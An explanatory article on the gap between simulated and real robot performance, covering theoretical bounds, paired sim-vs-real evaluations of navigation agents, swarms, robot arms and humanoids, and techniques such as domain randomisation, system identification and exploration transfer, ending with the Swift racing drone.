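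Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this sum counts some errors twice. Once part of the probability has gone astray, it can't go astray again. At least a share 1 − ε of whatever still agrees continues to agree after each step, so the overlap after *t* steps is at least (1 − ε)*ᵗ*. With equal rewards, their improved limit is:

largest difference, as a share of the maximum value = γε / (1 − γ + γε)

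At γ = 0.99, this gives 9.0% for an error of 0.1% per step and about 50% for an error of 1%. Lobel and Parr also prove that this limit can't be lowered. Their example is much like a robot that earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright. If the robot never falls in simulation, its value there is 100. If in reality it has a 1% chance of falling at each step and can't get up, its real value is about 50.

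These limits apply to any policy. The policy that is best in simulation can fall short of the policy that is best in reality by at most twice the limit, because the simulator may overvalue the first and undervalue the second.

### Errors that a policy can return to

Measuring errors by probability works badly for most physics engines, because their motion is usually deterministic. If a simulated ball always lands a millimetre from where the real one does, the two outcomes have no overlap, so ε equals 1 however small the distance. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) derive a limit that instead multiplies the distance between the predicted and actual next states by how sharply a policy's value can change between nearby states. A steady walk can tolerate a foot landing a millimetre off, but the same error may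 make a robot with a fast, unstable gait fall. This fits what Mouret and colleagues found on their four-legged robot.

Dann and colleagues also explain why good average accuracy offers little protection. A policy's value depends on errors in the states it visits, and a policy can learn to visit the same state repeatedly. Suppose a simulator is perfect except in one state out of a thousand, where it gives an undeserved reward of 1. A policy that visits all states equally often gains an average of 0.001 per step from this error, while one that learns to stay in the faulty state gains 1 per step.

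According to a theorem in their paper, the gap between simulation and reality is at most a constant times the largest total error any policy can accumulate. Finding the policy with the largest total error is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is the simulator's error at each step. The algorithms that train robots would therefore be good at finding a simulator's faults. An ordinary agent receives reward for its task rather than for errors, so training steers it only towards errors that improve its score.

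### Which discoveries are false?

None of these results can identify a particular false discovery. The simulation optimisation bias is an average over many possible samples of domains, and the simulation lemma describes the worst case. A policy can work exactly as well on a real robot as in simulation even when the lemma allows a difference of 50%.

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting estimates by combining them with prior expectations. Suppose that the true values of policies and the simulator's errors both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Then, on average, half of a policy's lead over the average score is real. The best of 10,000 policies would lead by about 5.5, of which about 2.7 would be real. If the errors were a tenth as large as the differences between policies, about 99% of the lead would be real. Ben-Haim asks where these distributions would come from. Estimating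 the spread of a simulator's errors would take trials on the real machine, and the result would still be an average over many policies.

The calculation also treats errors as unrelated to what a strategy does. In 2010, Sylvain Koos and colleagues proposed that the best solutions in simulation often rely on effects that the simulator models badly (their work is reviewed in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021). If so, the top-scoring policies will tend to have larger errors than ordinary ones, and an adjustment based on ordinary policies will leave the top scores too high.

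## How often do simulated results fail on physical robots?

Only trials on robots can show how wrong simulated scores usually are. The most informative are paired trials, in which a team runs the same policies on the same task in a simulator and on a robot. These experiments cover too little of robotics to establish a general failure rate, but they do distinguish two kinds of failure.

A policy can score lower on the robot than in simulation (a performance drop), or method A can beat method B in simulation but lose to it on the robot (a rank reversal). A rank reversal undermines a claimed discovery more than a performance drop does, because the claim is usually that a new strategy is better than an old one. Suppose a new gait covers 10 metres in simulation and the old one covers 8. If both lose 3 metres on the robot, the new gait is still better, but if the new one loses 5 and the old one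 loses 1, the old gait wins by 7 metres to 5.

Reversals are also harder to notice than drops. Teams see a drop as soon as they run the new policy on a robot, but to find a reversal they have to run the policy that lost in simulation too, which they have little reason to do.

### Sliding along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, asked whether results from the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a navigation contest run in simulation, would hold on a physical robot. Some of the team had helped to create the contest's simulator, Habitat, which simulates scanned buildings. In the team's version of the task, an agent had to reach a point given as a distance and a direction. At each step it could turn 30 degrees, move forward 25 centimetres or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal.

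The team arranged cardboard obstacles in a real room in three ways, scanned each arrangement and loaded the scans into the Habitat simulator. They used reinforcement learning to train nine navigation models in scans of other buildings. The models differed in their input (colour images, measured depth, or depth estimated from colour images) and in their simulator settings during training. Each model made 45 runs in the replica and 45 in the real room on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, with the same starting points and goals. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours.

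To compare the results, Kadian and colleagues proposed the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient, or SRCC. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation, calculated across models:

SRCC = Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*rᵢ* − *r̄*) / √[ Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)² × Σ (*rᵢ* − *r̄*)² ]

Here *sᵢ* is the score of model *i* in simulation, *rᵢ* is its score on the robot, and *s̄* and *r̄* are the averages over all models. An SRCC of 1 means the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. If every model loses the same amount on the robot, the SRCC does not change.

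With the contest's settings, the SRCC for success was only 0.18. Nearly every model succeeded almost every time in the replica, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. A second score, which also rewards short routes, had an SRCC of 0.60, but 9 of the 36 pairs of models ranked in the opposite order on the robot. For example, a model that estimated depth from colour images scored 0.80 in simulation, while one that measured depth scored 0.70. On the robot, they scored 0.58 and 0.64.

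One cause was that agents in Habitat slid along walls they hit instead of stopping. Many simulators and game engines allow this because it makes movement smooth for human players. The trained agents used sliding to take shortcuts, but the real robot stops when its bump sensors touch something. Habitat also measured each slide as a straight line between its two ends, even where that line went through a wall, so an agent could appear to take a route shorter than the shortest possible one. Sliding, like box surfing in hide-and-seek, came from a rule about how agents move, so solving the equations of motion more accurately would not have removed it.

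The team then tested the same nine models under 22 simulator settings, combining sliding on or off with 11 levels of random error in the agent's movements. The best setting, with sliding off and no movement error, raised the SRCC to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the score that rewards short routes, and reduced the reversals to 5 of 36. The contest's settings also had no movement error, so the whole improvement came from turning off sliding.

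These correlations may be a little too high, because the team chose the best of 22 settings using the same models and room. The choice has a clear physical explanation, though, which makes luck less likely.

Kadian and colleagues write that policies that rely on sliding "fail disastrously in the real world", but their average results are less extreme. The three models trained with sliding scored between 0.58 and 0.64 on the robot. The one that used colour images beat both colour-image models trained without sliding, which scored 0.33 and 0.44. Those two had also trained with movement errors, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the scores suggest that sliding harmed the simulator's value as a test more than it harmed the policies.

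### Swarms whose ranking disappeared

A ranking of methods in simulation can also disappear on physical robots, rather than reverse. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) tested nine versions of neuro-evolution, in which artificial evolution designs a neural network. The networks controlled swarms of 20 small robots in five missions, including foraging and gathering in one place. Each method produced ten controllers per mission, or 450 in all, which the team tested in simulation and on the robots.

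The team compared the nine neuro-evolution methods with a random walk and with Chocolate, a method that assembles controllers from simple behaviours that people wrote in advance. In simulation, all nine clearly beat the random walk and generally performed about as well as Chocolate, sometimes better. On the robots, the few differences among the nine disappeared, and all of them did significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than the random walk.

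The random walk scored about the same in simulation and in reality. The simulator was therefore reasonably accurate for a behaviour that nobody had optimised in it, and the evolved networks did badly because evolution had fitted them to the simulator's errors. Hasselmann and colleagues think the simulated friction was one such error, since simulated robots slipped past each other and along the walls while real ones got stuck. Every method had used the standard precautions of adding noise to the simulator and varying the starting conditions.

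### The best simulated gait against the best real one

A search can find gaits that work better on a physical robot by accepting a lower score in simulation. Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux showed this in a 2013 paper with their four-legged robot. Their search looked for gaits that carried the robot far in simulation and that the simulator predicted well. It used about ten trials on the robot to estimate how well the simulator predicted a gait.

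*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) compares the results:

| Goal of the search | Distance in simulation | Distance on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated distance only | 1.29 m | 0.41 m |
| Simulated distance and transferability | 1.19 m | 1.09 m |

The gait that walked 10 centimetres less in simulation walked 68 centimetres farther on the robot, so the ranking of the two gaits reversed.

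A search that avoids whatever the simulator models badly may also miss some of the best strategies that would work on the robot. Mouret and colleagues put the greatest possible distance at about 1.5 metres both in the simulator and on the robot, and the search with two goals found neither optimum. They expect the best real gaits to be finely tuned as well, so a cautious search may miss some of them.

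### Robot arms in 2025 and 2026

Most recent paired measurements involve robot arms that handle household objects. Many of the policies are vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) tested five policies on a low-cost robot arm and a digital replica of it. None had been trained on real data from the set-up. Four were vision-language-action models, and the fifth was a language model that wrote code and used one of these models for grasping. The tasks included putting objects in a bin and placing one object between two others. Every policy succeeded more often in simulation than on the real arm, by 9 to 31 percentage points, but the five ranked in the same order in both. Some of the real differences were small. The language model succeeded in 29 of 45 real trials, and the model it used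 for grasping succeeded in 24 of 45 on its own, a gap that chance could easily produce.

Errors in a physics engine can change such a ranking. Zhou and colleagues, who traced the flying cans to a constant in PhysX, compared five models on five simulated tasks and three real ones. A model called HyVLA came first in the original engine, with 90 successes in 100 tests, but fourth on the robot, with 20 in 30. Three of the ten pairs of models ranked in the opposite order on the robot. After the team repaired the engine, no pairs were reversed, although two models tied.

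Studies like this often report Spearman's correlation, which is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks instead of scores. The repair raised it from 0.40 to 0.97. Another common measure, mean maximum rank violation, depends on how large the reversals are. As *SimFoundry* (2026) explains, each policy's score is the largest difference in real success between it and any policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, or zero if there are no reversals. The measure is the average of these scores. For the original engine, it is 0.08, or 8 percentage points of real success.

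The near-perfect ranking after the repair is less reliable than it looks. Zhou and colleagues trained each model further on real demonstrations before testing it on the robot, so the policies tested in simulation and on the robot were not identical. They also ran HyVLA another 200 times in the repaired engine, and its overall success rate of 97% would rank it above a model with 95% that did slightly better on the robot.

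Nor do contact errors explain every reversal. Zhou and colleagues also ran eight models on seven tasks from another benchmark, RoboDojo, with 360 simulated tests per model, and compared the results with RoboDojo's published real success rates:

| Model | Success in simulation | Success on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| InternW0 | 39.7% | 31.7% |
| OpenWAM | 19.4% | 24.4% |
| π0.5 | 17.1% | 12.8% |
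| X-VLA | 15.8% | 3.3% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 5.2% | 3.9% |
| π0 | 3.6% | 1.7% |
| InternVLA-A1 | 2.1% | 7.2% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 1.7% |

Four of the 28 pairs are reversed, and three of those involve InternVLA-A1. Removing the tests with contact errors did not change the order of any pair. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) found weaker agreement for nine models, with Spearman correlations between 0.18 and 0.58. Success fell most on tasks that need precise alignment or complex contact, such as hanging mugs and inserting tubes.

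When a simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order, it is often because the simulator is accurate for one policy and not for the other. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compared two policies in nine combinations of scene and task, and in eight of them the policy that did better in simulation also did better on the robot. In the ninth, which involved a cup, the first policy succeeded 37.5% of the time in simulation and 40% on the robot, while the second fell from about 74% in simulation to 35% on the robot.

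Simulators can also underestimate real success. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below real success, though the simulated ranking of the three policies was correct on both tasks. Agreement on one measure doesn't guarantee agreement on another. *MANIGUARD* (2026) tested three policies in four matched settings, with 30 trials per policy per setting in simulation and 30 on a real arm. The simulated and real rankings of the policies matched in every setting, but the rate at which the policies broke safety requirements in simulation had almost no correlation with the real rate (0.09).

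Most of these results are weak evidence about strategies found by search, because the policies learned largely by imitating people. Hickok's vision-language-action models, for example, trained on 3,629 demonstrations of a person steering the simulated arm. They did not try actions to see what raised a score, so they had little chance to find an exploit. This may be why their ranking held up better on physical robots than the rankings of Kadian's navigation agents and Hasselmann's swarms.

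Other studies take policies trained on real data and test them in a simulator. *X2Real* (2026) did this with one model and found a correlation between simulated and real results of 0.96 across general manipulation tasks and 0.74 across all tasks. Such studies can show that a simulator is useful for testing, but their policies never trained in it and so had no chance to adapt to its errors.

### Navigation and humanoid robots

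*Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (Chua, Scicluna and Paul, 2026) reports a navigation test in which Spot, a four-legged robot, searched for 11 kinds of object on a university floor. Spot succeeded in 30 of 66 trials, or 45.5%, compared with 53.9% in simulation. With 66 trials, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so chance alone could explain the difference. The simulation also used different buildings and a different set of objects.

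Recent papers on humanoid robots report many successes on physical robots, but few test the same trained policy both in simulation and on a robot. *LocoManiLab* (2026) tested three policies on three tasks, with 20 simulated and ten real trials per task. The policies ranked in the same order in both settings, but each was trained separately on simulated demonstrations for the simulator and on real ones for the robot. The comparison therefore shows which kind of model learns better in each setting, but not whether a particular trained policy transfers from simulation to a robot.

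*Zero-HLM* (2026) trained a humanoid policy on 800 simulated demonstrations, and it succeeded in 69 of 100 real trials. A policy trained on 100 real demonstrations succeeded in 23. This is good evidence that simulated training can work, but it doesn't measure how much performance the first policy lost outside the simulator. *Towards a General Humanoid Loco-Manipulation Model via Egocentric Whole-Body Human Data Pretraining* (2026) reports 90% success in simulation and 62.5% on a real robot, but the tasks were different, so the difference doesn't measure that loss either.

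Paired counts are also scarce for walking, balancing and other whole-body movement, where policies often do come from reinforcement learning in simulation. *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026) reports running a policy unchanged on a Unitree G1 humanoid, which crouched, danced and kept its balance when people pushed it. The paper presents these as examples and gives no success rate. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) describes evaluation methods for legged robots as more limited than those for robot arms.

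### How much a matching ranking proves

Ranking a few policies correctly is weak evidence that a simulator predicts performance on physical robots. A random ordering of three policies would be correct one time in six, and a random ordering of five would be correct one time in 120. *H2RBench* (2026) compared four methods per task and combined the results across tasks, because correlations based on four methods were too unstable.

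One unusually good or bad policy can also produce a high correlation. *AnyRank* (2026) describes a set of policies for which tests in a simulator learned from video seemed to predict real performance well. Most of the correlation came from one outlier, and the tests ranked the other policies poorly.

Published results may make simulators look more reliable than they are. Many of the highest correlations come from teams presenting their own simulator, who have a reason to show that it works. One such team found that its simulator, SIMPLER, could rank real policies. According to Hickok, a later study with five policies and 1,115 real trials found only weak agreement between SIMPLER's ranking and the ranking from the real trials. Teams may also abandon a policy that fails on a robot without publishing the failure, and nobody knows how often this happens. Chua and colleagues list several navigation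 methods that their developers tested only in simulation, and others whose developers reported success on a robot without analysing the failures.

### Failures of perception

A policy can fail on a robot because it misreads its surroundings, even if its strategy is physically sound. Of Spot's 36 failures, 15 ended at the wrong object and 14 ran out of time before the robot detected the target. In two more, an operator stopped it as it tried to walk through glass. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which changes in lighting and camera position reduced success by 30 to 50%. Humanoids can also misjudge their own position and movement. *BeyondMimic* (2025) attributes occasional failures, such as when the robot gets up from the ground, to drift in these estimates.

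In *simDP*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation, froze the part that chooses movements and retrained only the part that processes images, using real demonstrations. On four tasks, the resulting policy did about as well as policies trained only on a limited set of real demonstrations, and sometimes better. The movements learned in simulation were therefore usable on the real arm once the image processing had been retrained.

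Better sensors can separate a model's failures from those of the robot's hardware. Kadian and colleagues found that position estimates from the LoCoBot's own sensors were off by about 40 centimetres, twice the distance allowed for success. They fitted a laser scanner that reduced the error to about 7 centimetres. Without it, a model could have failed only because the robot's position estimate was wrong.

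## What makes a simulated strategy more likely to work on a real machine?

The wall-sliding navigators, slipping gaits and evolved swarms did worse on robots partly because their strategies depended on features found only in the simulator. Designers can make such strategies score badly during training or make the simulator more like the real machine. Each technique removes only some of these strategies, and several also remove strategies that would work on a real machine.

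### Hiding errors in noise

The oldest approach is to add random noise to the simulator, so that a strategy can't depend on details the simulator gets wrong. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), tested how much noise to add. They evolved neural networks for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across, which had to avoid obstacles or drive towards a lamp. Their simulator had no noise, the amount they had measured on the robot, or twice that amount. They ran evolution five times per task at each level and scored, out of 10, how closely the real behaviour matched the simulated behaviour:

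| Noise in the simulator | Avoiding obstacles | Seeking the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

These are subjective scores for a few controllers, and the individual failures are more informative. In a simulation without noise, one network circled the arena by always turning exactly 90 degrees. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it strayed from the route and hit obstacles on the side where the network could not detect them.

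Another network, evolved with double noise, reached the lamp easily in simulation but mostly jittered from side to side on the robot. It drove forward only when the sensors on both sides registered enough light, and when the robot faced the lamp, both readings fell just short. The network had evolved to rely on the simulator's extra noise, which often pushed the readings over the threshold, but the real noise was too weak to do so.

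*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) proposes changing the simulator from one trial to the next. A controller's score is its average over several trials, so a strategy that relies on one version of the simulator will score badly in the others. The designer chooses a "base set" of interactions that the behaviour needs, such as how the wheels respond to commands, and varies these slightly so that controllers learn to tolerate modelling errors. The designer varies everything else in the program so much that a reliable controller has to ignore it.

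Jakobi tested the method with a T-shaped maze. A lamp shone on the Khepera from one side of a corridor, and at the junction the robot had to turn towards that side. His simulator, about 300 lines of code, represented the maze as two separate corridors. It moved the robot down the first, then rotated it and dropped it into the middle of the second. This left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze had an opening, so in each trial the simulator made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall high, low or random. Evolution took about four hours. In 60 real trials, the robot turned the correct way every time, even in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than the simulated corridors, which were 13 to 23 centimetres wide.

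The method protects only against features that the designer thinks to vary. Jakobi considered identifying these features the hardest part, because many are accidental by-products of how the program was written.

### Modelling only what success requires

Jakobi called such programs minimal simulations. An eight-legged robot with 16 motors was harder to simulate because nobody could easily predict what would happen when its legs clashed or its belly dragged. In *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998), Jakobi left these events out of the simulation, since they don't occur when the robot walks well.

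Jakobi's simulator multiplied each leg's movement by a number between 0 and 1, which was larger the closer the leg was to the ground, then added up the results for each side. So a leg waving in the air could slow the robot down, which is physically unrealistic. But the fastest way to walk in this simulator was to lift the returning legs as high as possible, which also makes sense on a real floor. Jakobi reports that the evolved controllers transferred perfectly.

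A simulator this inaccurate about bad walking is useful only if bad walking still scores badly in it. If dragging the belly had earned a high score, evolution could have selected a movement that the simulator did not model.

### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation applies Jakobi's idea to the parameters of a physics engine or the appearance of a simulated scene. In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector on crude computer-generated images with random lighting, textures and camera positions, and it worked on real images. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, randomised the physics of a task in which a robot arm pushes a puck to a target. Their training loop works as follows:

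1. Choose a random target and random values for 95 parameters, including the mass of each arm segment, the puck's friction and the height of the table.
2. Let the policy attempt the task. Most values stay fixed during the attempt, but sensor noise and the time between actions change at every step.
3. Give a reward of −1 for each step with the puck away from the target and 0 for each step with it there, then store the attempt.
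4. Replay stored attempts, sometimes treating a place the puck did reach as the target, so that failures also provide examples of success.
5. Update a network that estimates future reward and knows the true parameter values, then update the policy, which does not know them.
6. Repeat with new values.

The resulting policy has a high average score across the whole range of parameters. It performed about as well on the real arm as in simulation, with no further training.

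In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) used the technique at OpenAI to train a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a requested orientation. They multiplied masses by 0.5 to 1.5, friction by 0.7 to 1.3 and joint damping by 0.3 to 3. They also added delays, slack in the motors and small random pushes on the block.

Andrychowicz and colleagues withheld some sensor readings from the policy because the sensors were too hard to simulate. The hand's touch sensors, for example, measure fluid pressure in the fingertips, which also depends on temperature and the weather. Without these readings, the policy could not exploit errors in how the sensors were simulated. The trained policy worked on the real hand. The team attributes this to the randomisation and calibration, the policy's memory and the scale of training, which was about two years of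 simulated experience per hour.

In 2019, OpenAI automated the choice of ranges for a hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that the program widened the ranges whenever the policy became successful.

### A gait that needs friction of 0.8

Suppose a search finds two gaits for a robot. With the precise gait, the robot covers 10 metres if the friction coefficient is between 0.78 and 0.82, but otherwise falls after 1 metre. With the tolerant gait, it covers 7 metres at any friction coefficient from 0.4 to 1.0.

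If every training run uses friction of 0.8, the precise gait wins. If friction varies evenly from 0.4 to 1.0, the precise gait works in only one run in 15, and its average distance is:

(1/15) × 10 + (14/15) × 1 = 1.6 metres

| Gait | Average when training at 0.8 | Average when training from 0.4 to 1.0 | Real floor at 0.6 | Real floor at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 10 m | 1.6 m | 1 m | 10 m |
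| Tolerant | 7 m | 7 m | 7 m | 7 m |

Randomising the friction makes the search choose the tolerant gait. This avoids a false discovery if the real floor has a friction of 0.6, but if the friction is 0.8, the search discards a true discovery and the robot travels 3 metres less. The search would choose the precise gait only if the friction range were narrower than 0.06, so the designers would need to know the real friction to within about 0.03.

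A third hypothetical gait drags one foot quickly along the floor, in a simulator where friction doesn't depend on sliding speed. It covers 9 metres at every friction coefficient from 0.4 to 1.0, so it beats the other two. Real friction varies with speed, and if this foot grips less when it moves fast, the gait may fail on every real floor. Randomising the coefficient can't reveal the error, because the simulator's friction equation leaves out speed whatever the coefficient is.

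Random pushes, like those applied to OpenAI's simulated block, can partly compensate for physics the simulator leaves out. They probably work best when the missing effect is small and irregular, and less well when a strategy triggers the same simulator error at every step.

### Moving the simulator towards the machine

System identification means estimating a simulator's parameters from measurements of the real machine. Engineers record the robot's movements and commands, replay the commands in the simulator and adjust parameters such as mass, friction and delay until the simulated movements match. One measure of the mismatch, which Aljalbout and colleagues call offline replay error, is the average squared distance between the simulated and real states:

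replay error = (1/*T*) Σ ‖simulated state − real state‖²

Here *T* is the number of steps. A good match removes strategies that rely on wrong parameter values, and it can preserve a precise strategy like the 0.8 gait. But the match covers only the movements in the recording, so if the robot never dragged a foot quickly, a low replay error doesn't show whether the third gait would work.

If a simulator's equations are wrong, there may be no parameter values that make it match the real machine. Engineers can then train a network on real data to correct the simulator's output, which is called residual modelling. Aljalbout and colleagues describe networks that add missing friction and flexibility, or correct the simulated shape of a soft, air-powered arm. Kaufmann and colleagues similarly used flight data to correct Swift's simulator. Other teams instead correct the commands, so that each has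 the same effect in the simulator as it would on the robot.

Motors are a frequent target because most simulators assume they respond instantly. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) trained a four-legged robot in 4,096 parallel simulations, with foot friction that varied from 0.4 to 1.1. Varying the friction did not make up for the unrealistic simulated motors, and policies had serious trouble on the real robot until the team added a neural network that modelled the motors.

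Learned corrections are also limited by their data. A search can still find movements unlike any in the recordings, where the network has to extrapolate and its corrections may be wrong.

### Adapting while the robot is running

When friction is unknown, a policy with memory can adjust its gait based on how the robot responds to its first few commands, rather than always using a single cautious gait. In the invented example, a policy that used the precise gait at a friction of 0.8 and the tolerant gait at other friction levels would average 7.2 metres if it could identify the friction instantly.

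Peng and colleagues gave their policy memory for this reason. A later method, rapid motor adaptation (2021), trains an encoder, a network that summarises the robot's surroundings and condition in a few numbers. In simulation, the encoder learns from facts that a real robot can't observe directly, such as the exact friction. The policy uses the inferred summary to choose its actions.

Adaptation recovers some of the precise strategies that randomisation alone would discard. It works if the real machine resembles some setting from training. If the simulator lacks an effect, the policy has not been trained to recognise it and may respond as if it were something else, such as a heavier load.

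### Penalising jerky and forceful movement

Many teams reduce the reward when the agent gives large commands or changes them suddenly, and some also penalise speed, acceleration or power. These penalties discourage strategies like the twitching of Sims's swimmers. They also keep the robot away from fast movements, where motor delays and errors in simulated contact matter most.

A penalty for jerky movement doesn't rule out exploits, however. If an exploit adds 50 points and the penalty subtracts 10, the agent still gains 40. The penalty doesn't affect smooth exploits, such as sliding along a wall, and it can eliminate fast strategies that would work on the real machine.

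### When randomisation costs more than it gains

With too much variation, a search may find no good policy. Muratore and colleagues add that the work of estimating a policy's average score grows exponentially with the number of random parameters, and that very low masses can make a simulation numerically unstable. Randomisation can therefore create new flaws to exploit. With Sims's Euler method, for example, cutting the mass of a weight on a spring to a quarter quadruples the false energy gain per step.

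The style of a movement can get worse too. *HuMBLE* (2026) trained humanoid robots to move like people. The policies looked fine in simulation, but on real ground the stiff ankles made the robots stumble whenever a foot landed at an unexpected angle. The team added random bumps to the simulated ground, starting halfway through the training of the first policy, the "teacher", which let it learn the human style on flat ground first.

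Randomising the physics is sometimes unnecessary. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey got good matches between simulation and reality with carefully measured parameters and realistic noise, without varying the parameters between trials. They noted that their robot, the Khepera, is probably much easier to simulate than most, so their result may not extend to a walking humanoid.

Strategies learned in a more detailed simulator don't always transfer better. Jakobi's maze program is one example. For navigation, Batra and co-authors report better transfer from lower-fidelity simulation in *Rethinking sim2real*, cited in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026). Aljalbout and colleagues describe research in which a learned model that was accurate mainly near high-reward states led to better control than one with uniform accuracy. A rough simulator also runs faster, which allows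 more training, and it may have fewer details for a policy to exploit. But its simplifications have to be harmless for the task, unlike the sliding rule in Habitat.

### Transferring a way to explore

All of these techniques search for the solution in simulation. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead use the simulator to teach the robot how to explore, and the robot then learns the solution from real data. Bumping into a puck in many different ways takes less precision than pushing it to an exact place, so exploration learned in simulation should still work when the simulator has larger errors.

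A task like a combination lock illustrates the advantage of using a simulator to learn how to explore. Suppose a robot chooses between two actions at each step, and the simulator is wrong only about what happens near the end. The best policy in simulation always chooses the second action, but the best policy in reality always chooses the first. The robot can discover this only by choosing the first action 19 times in a row, which random choices would produce about once in 524,000 attempts. A policy trained in simulation to reach every state would complete that sequence directly, because the simulator is right about the earlier steps.

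Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, combining exploration policies with random actions can reduce the number of real attempts needed from exponential to polynomial in the length of the task. The conditions are strict enough that, for a 20-step version of the lock, the guarantee holds only if the simulator assigns no more than about six millionths of the probability to the wrong outcomes at each step.

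They also tested the idea on a real arm that had to push a puck to the edge of a table. In simulation, they trained 15 exploration policies, each rewarded both for doing the task and for behaving differently from the others. These policies then collected data on the real arm, and a separate policy trained on that data succeeded in all six runs. A policy that had solved the task in simulation and was then trained further on the arm failed in all six. Policies trained with domain randomisation had also failed without further training.

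Six runs of one simple task are limited evidence, and the method requires time on a robot that can explore safely. But it changes which simulator errors matter, because the final policy learns from real pushes and a false success in the simulator cannot be mistaken for a real one. A poor simulator can still cause the method to miss a good strategy if none of the exploration policies go near it.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

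Teams now usually combine these techniques. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend reducing the reality gap as far as possible, training the policy to cope with what remains, testing it on the robot, then adjusting the simulator and retraining. Randomisation remains standard. For example, *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) varied a legged robot's mass, foot size, motor strength and delays, the ground's friction and softness, and gravity. Real gravity barely changes from one floor to another, so varying it is presumably meant to stop the policy from relying on exact physics.

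Researchers increasingly use real data to decide what to vary in the simulator and by how much. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a method that estimates the best ranges from recordings from the robot. These ranges can also compensate for effects missing from the simulator. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) goes further and adapts policies for legged robots using dynamics learned from real data.

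If a team keeps changing its simulator until a policy works on the robot, the last transfer still counts as "zero-shot", even though the robot's test results influenced which policy was chosen. A fair estimate of the policy's success rate therefore requires new trials, ideally on floors and objects not used in the adjustments.

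## Which new control strategies from simulation have worked on physical systems?

A policy can work on a real machine without discovering anything. It may repeat a movement that athletes or engineers already use, or do no better than the controller it replaced. A confirmed discovery has to meet three conditions:

1. The strategy differs from existing practice.
2. It came from training in a simulator, not from demonstrations or a designer's instructions.
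3. Someone tested it on a physical system against a baseline, such as an older controller or a skilled person.

The hardest part of testing a new control strategy is making a fair comparison. If a drone has both a new way of turning and faster reactions than its opponent, winning a race doesn't show that the new turn helped.

### Swift's tighter turns

The racing drone Swift comes close to meeting all three conditions. Kaufmann and colleagues raced it against three champions, who had a week to practise on the track:

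| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover, 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta, twice MultiGP World Cup champion | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper, three times Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |

Swift won 15 of its 25 races against human pilots, but this alone is weak evidence that it was better. If they had been evenly matched, Swift would still have won at least 15 about one time in five. However, four of its ten losses came from hitting the opponent and four from hitting a gate, so a human pilot beat it on speed only twice. The lap times are stronger evidence. Over hundreds of laps, Swift was faster on average and more consistent than any of the three pilots, and its best race time was half a second faster than the best human time.

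Part of this lead came from Swift's faster reactions, which let it leave the starting podium an average of 120 milliseconds before the human pilots. Swift also flew tighter turns and rotated to face the next gate later than the human pilots did. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that people are used to keeping the gate in view, while Swift learned to fly parts of some manoeuvres using other cues, such as data from its motion sensors.

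A pilot might not be able to copy this completely, because Swift's sensors measure the drone's acceleration, which a pilot on the ground can't feel. The pilots had an advantage too, since their cameras delivered 120 images a second and Swift's delivered only 30.

Swift took a different line through the turns than three champions did, and nobody had demonstrated that line to it. The team timed Swift against the champions section by section on a real track. How much of the line came from simulation remains uncertain, because the team used real flights to correct the simulator.

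### What the real flights added

Kaufmann and colleagues corrected Swift's simulator in four steps:

1. They trained a policy in simulation.
2. They flew it on the real track for three full runs, about 50 seconds in total, while external cameras tracked the drone's exact position.
3. They modelled two kinds of error. For the drone's estimates of its own position, velocity and orientation, they used Gaussian processes, a statistical method that can generate many plausible patterns of error. For its motion, they looked up the five most similar moments in the recordings and used the unexplained acceleration at those moments.
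4. They added both models to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

Repeating the process with new flights changed the lap time by about 0.02 seconds, compared with Swift's 0.16-second lead over the human pilots.

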